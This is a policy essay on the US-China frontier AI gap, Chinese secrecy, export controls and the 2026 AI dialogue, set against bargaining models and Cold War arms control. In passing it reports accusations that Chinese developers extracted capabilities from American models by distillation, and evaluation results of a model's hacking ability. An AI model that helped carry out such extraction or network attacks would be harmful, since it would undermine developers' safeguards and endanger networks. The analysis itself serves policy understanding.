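Chinese companies also reveal a good deal when they raise money. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to CAISI's report. Its market value rose from $7 billion at the listing to about $65 billion in July. A company with investors to attract has good reason to look strong. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. DeepSeek and Z.ai both published favourable scores and left out others, and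 CAISI could correct the misleading impression within weeks because it had the models' weights.

Beijing does not seem to mind the world knowing how well its companies are doing. The state-run China Daily reported Bloomberg's 3% figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). This is how a government acts when it wants its companies to look close behind, and it casts doubt on the idea that China as a whole is hiding its strength in AI.

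But this openness has limits and may not last. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time because of its hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Alibaba, long one of the main Chinese publishers of open-weight models, has not released the weights of its larger Qwen 4 model. Developers have less reason to release a model's weights once the model is good enough to sell at a high price or dangerous enough to worry the government.

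### What it can't see

Every estimate in the table compares models that somebody outside the developer could use, so none includes either country's best unreleased model. The true gap also depends on which side holds its models back for longer. Suppose that released Chinese models are eight months behind, and that American companies hold a new model back for four months before release while Chinese companies do so for two. If both sides progress at a steady pace, the true gap is 8 + 4 − 2, or ten months. If Chinese companies held theirs back for six months and American ones for two, it would be four months.

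These holding times are invented, and outsiders don't know the real ones. Chinese companies compete hard for users and investors, so they have a reason to release early. A government project with no customers would not, and such a project is the main way China could be much closer than the tests suggest. But it would need a great many chips and researchers, and China's best-known researchers mostly work for companies that publish.

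China's computing power is also partly hidden. Chinese developers have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through smugglers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Tom's Hardware describes data centres elsewhere in Asia that have long rented computing power to Chinese firms. A satellite survey of China would miss those rented chips, and analysts using it could overestimate or underestimate the capability of a building full of Huawei's weaker chips.

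Tests of public models can't measure how the Chinese army uses AI, so the United States has to rely on its spies and on what the army shows in exercises.

Even specialists in Chinese AI disagree about what the visible evidence means. In July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI" (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*). That same month he told a reporter, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on" (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns).

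### Two public shocks

The two biggest American alarms about Chinese AI so far came just after a Chinese company had published something. This suggests that secrecy is not what mainly alarms Americans. If it were, one would expect alarm to build while Chinese companies were quiet and to fade once outsiders could examine their work.

The first followed DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025. R1 was cheaper than comparable American models, and its release shook stock markets around the world. Chow writes that some experts had put China three years or more behind when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and that R1 did the most to reduce the estimated gap to months. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% in the months after R1's release.

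Investors worried mostly that if a cheap Chinese model was nearly as good, American companies might not earn back what they were spending on data centres. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, so the panic was out of proportion to the model's usefulness. As part of the US government's response, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to test Chinese models and publish the results. The first tests led to Lutnick's confident statement. In December 2025, CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek's previous model, though it noted that more Chinese companies were now reaching the top of the field in China.

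Kimi K3 caused the second shock. Axios declared that America's commanding lead was gone, and Chow wrote that it had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Moonshot's own results partly supported these claims. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 tests that Moonshot had published. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but beat Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

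Secrecy did play some part here. K3 surprised Washington because outsiders had not known how good Moonshot's next model would be. According to Axios, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month gap. CAISI had published its eight-month figure only in May. A surprise like this makes people distrust the current estimate, and they may wonder what else is coming. But this kind of secrecy is ordinary, since American companies don't announce how good their unfinished models are either.

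One week after K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI published their tests of it. One test simulated an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The results gave Americans some reassurance about K3's most dangerous skill, and CAISI could provide it so soon because Moonshot had made the model available.

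The commercial threat was larger than the military one, at least at first. K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, and businesses would be able to run it on their own computers. Axios thought this put pressure on American companies' prices, their enormous valuations and the case for building ever larger data centres. American AI companies would have had reason to worry about K3 even if Moonshot had not been Chinese.

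### The distillation advisory

In early September 2026, American agencies turned their attention from what Chinese models can do to how Chinese companies make them. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had aggressively and maliciously used *distillation* to extract capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of collecting millions of exchanges with its models. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation.

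The agencies were reacting to hidden conduct, so secrecy explains more of this episode than of the panics over R1 and K3. But the suspected conduct took place largely on American companies' servers, where the companies could see at least some of it. If anything, the advisory suggested that Chinese developers were weaker on their own than their test scores implied. It did not claim that China had a stronger model than anyone knew. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's poor results in hacking. That would make sense, since American companies block many hacking requests and a copier would get few useful answers.

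People disagree about how much of China's progress in AI comes from distillation. *GLM-5.3*, from the newsletter Interconnects, does not consider it the major factor, and finds it puzzling that American companies can't pull away despite having far more resources. An American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies if they depend heavily on copying, because they would have less to copy. But it would let them catch up if they could do nearly as well without copying.

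Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest, because they sell the models that they accuse rivals of copying and gain if the government helps to stop the copying. That doesn't make the accusation false. Any company whose products were being copied would have the same interest, and would also be in the best position to give evidence of it.

### Does China rule out an American slowdown?

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that Kimi K3 showed the United States should not slow AI development with excessive regulation, NDTV reports. Axios described a dilemma in which tougher safety rules might hold American companies back just as China sped up, but looser rules would raise the risk of releasing something dangerous.

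Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the industry to control its pace but thinks China limits how much it can slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead authoritarian states. If they slow by more, he argues, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible. People Qian met in Washington wanted stricter export controls and measures against distillation for the same reason.

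On this argument, the United States can slow down only by as much as it believes it leads, and uncertainty about the lead shortens the slowdown officials will allow. Suppose officials believe the lead is between four and eight months, but also fear that China has an unreleased model that would cut it by two months. An official who plans for the most likely case might allow a slowdown of about six months, but one who plans for the worst case would allow only two, even if the unreleased model does not exist. This is the clearest way Chinese opacity could make the United States race faster, and it resembles the worst-case reasoning of American missile analysts. The numbers are only an illustration, and the calculation ignores unreleased American models, which would make the lead longer.

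Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that better measurement would help much. Tests have shown Chinese models behind for the past year, yet Americans still describe China as catching up or winning. Some suspect that the tests miss something, or that China has a secret advantage that will soon appear. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the problem is mostly psychological, and that many claims about Chinese advantages treat ambitions as achievements or rest on a few selected examples.

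That is a serious objection to blaming opacity, because if officials would want a larger lead whatever the tests found, more Chinese openness would not slow the United States down. But unreleased models and uncounted chips sustain the suspicion Qian describes. Amodei's argument depends on China's intentions as well as its present capabilities. It assumes that Chinese projects would keep going at full speed while American ones slowed, which no test of a published model can confirm.

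These statements are also hard to treat as evidence because some of the speakers have other reasons to invoke China. Sacks already opposed heavy regulation, and American AI companies would mostly prefer less of it. For them, citing China sounds better than citing profit. Amodei is harder to explain this way because he is asking for limits on his own industry, although restrictions on Chinese rivals would also help his company. Probably some people who invoke China believe the threat, some find it useful, and many do both.

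### Slowing the rival down

A leader that fears losing its advantage can speed up its own work or try to slow its rival. Models of AI races usually include only the first option, but much of the American reaction to China has been an attempt to slow it down. The United States began to restrict sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, more than two years before R1.

Washington's latest step came in autumn 2026, when the Commerce Department tightened its rules on how foreign data centres lend computing power to Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware. The change followed a scandal involving Nvidia and the company Megaspeed. Z.ai has reportedly delayed its next releases for lack of chips, and DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's processors. American companies have strengthened their defences against distillation.

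Tom's Hardware suggests that these measures could widen the gap to nine months. The forecast is shaky, partly because it treats Barry's figure of six to seven months, which covers only hacking, as a measure of general ability. Still, the episode is the best recent example of Washington acting on something Chinese companies had kept quiet. They were using chips that American rules were meant to deny them, and they lost some of the supply when the arrangement became known. Secrecy had given them computing power for a few years, which is a real benefit to a trailing state. The episode ended with tighter rules, but the United States did not visibly speed up its own AI development.

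### Is this another missile gap?

The situation partly resembles the late 1950s. Rather like Sputnik, R1 and K3 were real, public achievements that led Americans to imagine a larger capability behind them. Some American groups also gain from a frightening estimate, as the Air Force did then. An AI company can use a narrow gap to argue against regulation or for restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

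The errors about Chinese AI, however, are much smaller. Some American forecasts of Soviet missile launchers were dozens of times too high. In 2026, serious estimates in months range roughly from DeepSeek's two to CAISI's eight, and much of that difference comes from the choice of tests. Unlike the missile analysts, CAISI can run the rival's models on its own computers.

The government's bias has also changed direction. Official estimates exaggerated the Soviet missile force, whereas CAISI gave one of the largest estimates of the American lead, and the Commerce Secretary celebrated it. The alarm in 2026 has come more from the press, investors and people who argue about regulation. They could examine the same public models as the government, so it is hard to blame their alarm mainly on secrecy.

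Fears about what China does hide could be exaggerated, as fears of a missile gap were in 1960, or roughly right. Historians can call the missile gap a mistake because they now know how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but nobody outside China has published a comparable count of its chips or a test of its best unreleased model. If more Chinese companies follow Alibaba and keep their best models closed, CAISI will have fewer models to download. It would then have to judge the closed ones from their public services, company claims, chip counts and whatever spies can learn, and its estimates would start to look more like the missile estimates of 1960.

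## Does secrecy strengthen the trailing state in negotiations?

Secrecy may get a trailing state better terms, because the leader can't rule out that it is strong. It may also prevent agreements that the leader will make only with a rival it knows to be weak. The United States began a dialogue with China on AI in September 2026, and has since had to decide what to offer without being sure how strong China is.

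### What doubt is worth in a bargain

In a simple example, two states divide a prize worth 1, which might be a disputed territory or access to chips and markets. If they fail to agree, they fight, the winner takes the prize, and each side suffers losses of 0.1. The trailing state has a 20% chance of winning if it is weak and a 40% chance if it is strong. A weak trailing state therefore expects 0.1 from fighting and accepts any offer of at least 0.1, while a strong one accepts nothing below 0.3.

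The leader makes one offer without knowing whether its rival is weak or strong. Either kind of rival accepts an offer of 0.3, which leaves the leader with 0.7. If the leader offers 0.1, a weak rival accepts and the leader keeps 0.9, but a strong rival fights and the leader expects only 0.5. If *q* is the chance that the rival is strong, the low offer gives the leader 0.9 − 0.4*q* on average, which is more than 0.7 only if *q* is below 50%.

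| Chance that the rival is strong | Leader's offer | Weak state gets | Strong state gets | Leader's average loss from not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3, by fighting | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3, by agreement | 0.08 |

If the leader sees a 60% chance that the trailing state is strong, it offers more than a weak state would require, and a weak state gains 0.2 from the leader's uncertainty. At 40%, the leader loses as much on average, but conflict destroys what it loses, so the trailing state doesn't gain it. In this example, secrecy therefore doesn't help a state that its rival already thinks is weak. The state would first have to give the leader some reason to think it is strong, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik.

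The gain also depends on how much a strong state differs from a weak one. If a strong state would win with a chance of only 0.25, it would settle for 0.15, so doubt could bring a weak state no more than 0.05. But the leader would now make the higher offer whenever it thought the rival at least 20% likely to be strong, because it would give up little by doing so. Most estimates of the gap in AI differ by a few months, which suggests a small gain of this kind, unless officials fear an unreleased Chinese model much better than the published ones.

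The strong state in the example gets 0.3 whatever happens, because the leader makes the only offer and keeps all of what the two states save by avoiding conflict. Real negotiators usually divide that saving. If they split it equally, a strong state would get 0.4 without secrecy, and a conflict caused by secrecy would leave it with 0.1 less. It would then have a reason to prove its strength if it expected a low offer, and Sobel's unraveling could begin.

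The logic comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*, in which a state that doesn't know its rival's strength has to weigh the chance of a better deal against a greater risk of war. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000) extends it to arms races, treating them as another costly result of bargaining between states that are unsure of each other.

*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) explains that even if two states begin with full knowledge of each other's forces, they have a reason to create doubt by arming in secret. Suppose that a weak state can become strong at a cost of 0.1. If the leader were sure the state had not armed, the state would gain by arming. If the leader were sure it had, the state could save its money by not arming. With the numbers above, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour only when the state arms half the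 time and the leader makes the high offer half the time. A quarter of negotiations then end in conflict. On average, both sides do as well as if the state had always armed openly, because the losses from conflict cancel out the savings on weapons.

"Conflict" here can include more than war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a related model in which it can also mean an arms race, sanctions, limited strikes or covert attempts to overthrow a government. In negotiations over AI, the most likely forms are probably tighter export controls and faster development on both sides.

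A trailing state can also demand too much. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a trade-off that the economist Thomas Schelling identified, between the benefits both sides would share from a deal and each side's wish for the best possible terms. A weak state that has passed for strong may refuse a good offer in the hope of a better one. If the leader then calls its bluff, the weak state is left with the 0.1 it expects from a conflict.

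### Deals that need a known gap

In some bargains, the leader offers its rival benefits in return for staying behind. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models an exchange in which the leader shares technology and the trailing state gives up a dangerous line of work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, since its members get help with civilian nuclear technology.

An exchange like this is risky for the leader if the trailing state is close behind, because the shared technology might help that state overtake it. If the trailing state is far behind, the leader can share more freely. To continue the example with more invented numbers, suppose the leader gains 0.2 if a weak rival takes the technology and stops its dangerous work, and loses 0.5 if a strong rival takes the technology and uses it to get ahead. The leader then shares only if it thinks the chance that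 its rival is strong is below about 29%. The next table assumes that the technology is worth 0.15 to a weak state and that the two sides negotiate over the prize separately.

| Leader's estimate that the rival is strong | Weak state's share of the prize | Does the leader share technology? | Weak state's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 29% | 0.1 | Yes | 0.25 |
| 29% to 50% | 0.1 | No | 0.1 |
| Above 50% | 0.3 | No | 0.3 |

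A weak state does worst when the leader moderately doubts that it is weak, because the leader is then too worried to share its technology but not worried enough to offer a larger part of the prize. With these numbers, the weak state does best when the leader's doubt is strong, but only by a small margin. If the technology were worth more than 0.2, the weak state would do best if the leader knew it was weak.

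Proving weakness is as hard in negotiations as in the models of races, and the leader would also want proof that the dangerous work had stopped. An agreement that starts with an exchange of technology therefore soon requires inspections.

### What inspectors learn besides

States could save a lot of money by agreeing to limit their arms. Military spending took about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016. Fear of secret cheating may seem to be what prevents these agreements, and Coe and Vaynman point out that a state can remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors. They argue that states usually refuse because monitoring reveals too much else, such as how to attack the base that an inspector visits.

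In Coe and Vaynman's main model, only one state can arm. In each period, the other state either makes it an offer or starts a conflict. The state that can arm chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. It can then invest in arms secretly. Monitoring sometimes misses an investment but never reports one that didn't happen. In an appendix, they show that the results are similar when both states can arm.

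If the state refuses monitoring, the leader has only its own spies and satellites, and a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The right side is what the state expects to gain by cheating. An investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ in each period. *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new arms than without a deal, and δ discounts later payoffs. The left side is the most the state could lose by cheating. *S* is what the two states together save by keeping the deal. The state loses its share of *S* if the investment succeeds, since new arms can't be hidden in this model, or if the leader detects an unsuccessful attempt, which happens with probability τ.

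Suppose λ = 0.1, *G* = 4, *k* = 0.02, δ = 0.95 and *S* = 1. The expected gain from cheating is then 0.36, and the leader must detect at least 31% of unsuccessful attempts for a deal to work. The table shows how much of the saving the trailing state must receive to stay honest.

| Attempts detected | Trailing state must receive | Most the leader can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.35 | Nothing, because the saving is only 1 |
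| 60% | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.42 | 0.58 |

If spies and satellites catch only 20%, the leader can't make honesty worthwhile even by handing over the entire saving. Inspections could raise detection to 60%, but the leader would then have to prefer its 0.41 to whatever the inspectors' knowledge added to its prospects in a conflict. If that knowledge were worth 0.5, the leader would break the deal and use it. The trailing state can foresee this and will keep the inspectors out. (This last step simplifies the model by ignoring how inspections change the punishment for cheating.)

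Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations, involving arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal how weak its forces were, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the construction of large warships, which governments could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The superpowers did agree to inspections in the few cases where they thought these would reveal little beyond compliance. Khrushchev's rejection of Open Skies is consistent with this.

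Iraq is the third case. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Duelfer's report put more weight on Saddam's fear of Iran. Both fears could have been real, and either would have made full openness dangerous even for a country with no banned weapons to hide.

Other researchers have blamed domestic politics for the rarity of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks on each side demand intrusive monitoring before they will trust an agreement, and that states refuse such monitoring because of what it reveals. Their explanation is hard to test from public statements alone, because a government that planned to cheat would also complain about espionage. It is more convincing when internal documents also show officials worrying about espionage.

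By refusing inspection, a trailing state protects its position if talks fail, but it gives up the better terms a leader might offer in return for a promise it could check. Agreement is even harder because civilian and military AI are intertwined. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that, with technology in general, states want to limit military uses without losing valuable civilian ones.

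### What could a trailing state reveal?

A trailing state can let inspectors see some facts and withhold others. Based on Coe and Vaynman's argument, it could choose by comparing how much each fact would reassure the leader with how much it would help the leader in a conflict. The table applies this comparison to AI by reasoning alone, since no government has yet published such an exchange.

| What the state reveals | Cost of secrecy it would reduce | What it would expose |
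|---|---|---|
| Test results | The leader's fear that a hidden model is nearly as good as its own, and the haste this causes | The tasks at which the model fails |
| Total computing power | The leader's fear of a very large secret project | How well export controls work, and how far the state relies on smuggled or rented chips |
| Methods | The leader's fear of a sudden breakthrough by an unfamiliar route | Ideas that the leader could copy |
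| Locations of data centres | Doubt about whether the declared total is complete | Targets for sabotage or attack |

Test results are the easiest information to share but also the easiest to misuse. They can prove that a state is strong but not that it is weak, so they help a strong state that wants a higher offer more than a weak one that wants to calm its rival. CAISI can already test published models. It would learn much more from the results of unreleased models if it could check that the developer had used its best model and had not made it underperform.

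The weak state could better address its problem by disclosing its total computing power. The total sets an upper limit on what the state could be training, so a low figure could rule out some of the leader's worst fears. But the leader would have to confirm the figure by visiting sites or comparing it with chip sales records. Chinese companies that had bought chips through smugglers could then lose their suppliers, because the figures wouldn't match.

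A trailing state that has found a shortcut to a more capable model would be foolish to explain it, because methods that improve capability are worth most to a rival. It loses little by sharing safety methods, such as tests for dangerous behaviour, and it gains if they prevent an accident that would harm both states. Evidence of careful testing might also encourage the leader to be careful, as Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment suggested. However, some safety methods also help improve capability, as when a test for hacking ability shows a developer how to increase it.

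If the trailing state fears an attack, the locations of its sites are the most dangerous information to share. In the earlier calculation about preventive attacks, a state far behind was safest when it let the leader see its slow progress but hid its sites. This approach would also suit a state that hopes to trade restraint for technology. A state close behind has a harder choice, because proof of its progress would bring a higher offer in the bargaining example but made an attack worthwhile in the attack calculation, even when its sites were hidden.

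The naval agreement between the wars suggests that states could avoid some of these difficulties by limiting only what the other side can already see. Very large data centres are the nearest equivalent to warships, since satellites can find many of them. An agreement about those sites would expose few new targets. It would not cover smaller sites, or large ones that a state had concealed, so the leader would have to decide whether what remained hidden was big enough to matter.

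States sometimes reveal a secret military capability to influence a rival, even though the rival may then find a defence. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long argue that a state is more willing to reveal a capability when it has others that could do the same job and the rival would struggle to counter it. By that reasoning, a government would keep quiet about a flaw it had found in its rival's power grid, because the rival could repair it within days, but might be more willing to show that its AI model is good at finding such flaws. A trailing state usually has fewer capabilities in reserve, so it loses more from each disclosure than the leader would from a similar one.

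### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials expected such talks to give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They offered this as a reason to talk, but the same kind of exposure makes states wary of inspections.

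The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in the United States in September, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's statement after Presidents Trump and Xi met later that month. Both governments said they would exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House promised another exchange by November, and China's State Council promised one in November. The statements used different names for the technology, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence".

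Bessent has since given more detail about what the United States expects to share. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two countries would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described the incident channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

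A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that Beijing was willing to continue exchanges through its intergovernmental dialogue with the United States, but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

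None of these public offers includes test results for unreleased models, total computing power, methods for building models or the locations of data centres. Advice on how to test a model would not show the United States how well a Chinese model had performed. An incident report would reveal more, since it would show that something had gone wrong and perhaps what the model could do. It would mainly help prevent accidents from spreading and stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The dialogue, as described so far, would do little to establish how far behind China is.

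In the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This discussion could reveal how careful each country is without revealing how capable its models are. However, the most dangerous models may be ones that nobody plans to release.

The talks offer no clear evidence that secrecy has won China better terms. On 20 November, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one that Chinese buyers could get under licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind". The Commerce Department tightened its rules on rented computing power the same week. The governments agreed on other subjects, including a plan to cut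 tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether uncertainty about Chinese AI affected those terms, because each side could have traded a concession on one subject for something on another.

In the same interview, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA found no such agreement in the written statements issued after the meeting. According to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's summary also mentioned human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear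 weapons in human hands, according to the same article.

Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the United States and China had confirmed that their next exchange on AI would take place on 27 November. It is not clear whether they met that day. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The reported military understanding, if both governments accept it, resembles the deals without inspections in Coe and Vaynman's model. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also have not said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. The understanding could still hold if neither government wants machines to make such decisions. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the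 Chinese armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. If that speed began to win battles, both sides would be tempted to remove the human. Each could confirm that the other still had a human involved only by examining the command systems that armed forces guard most closely.
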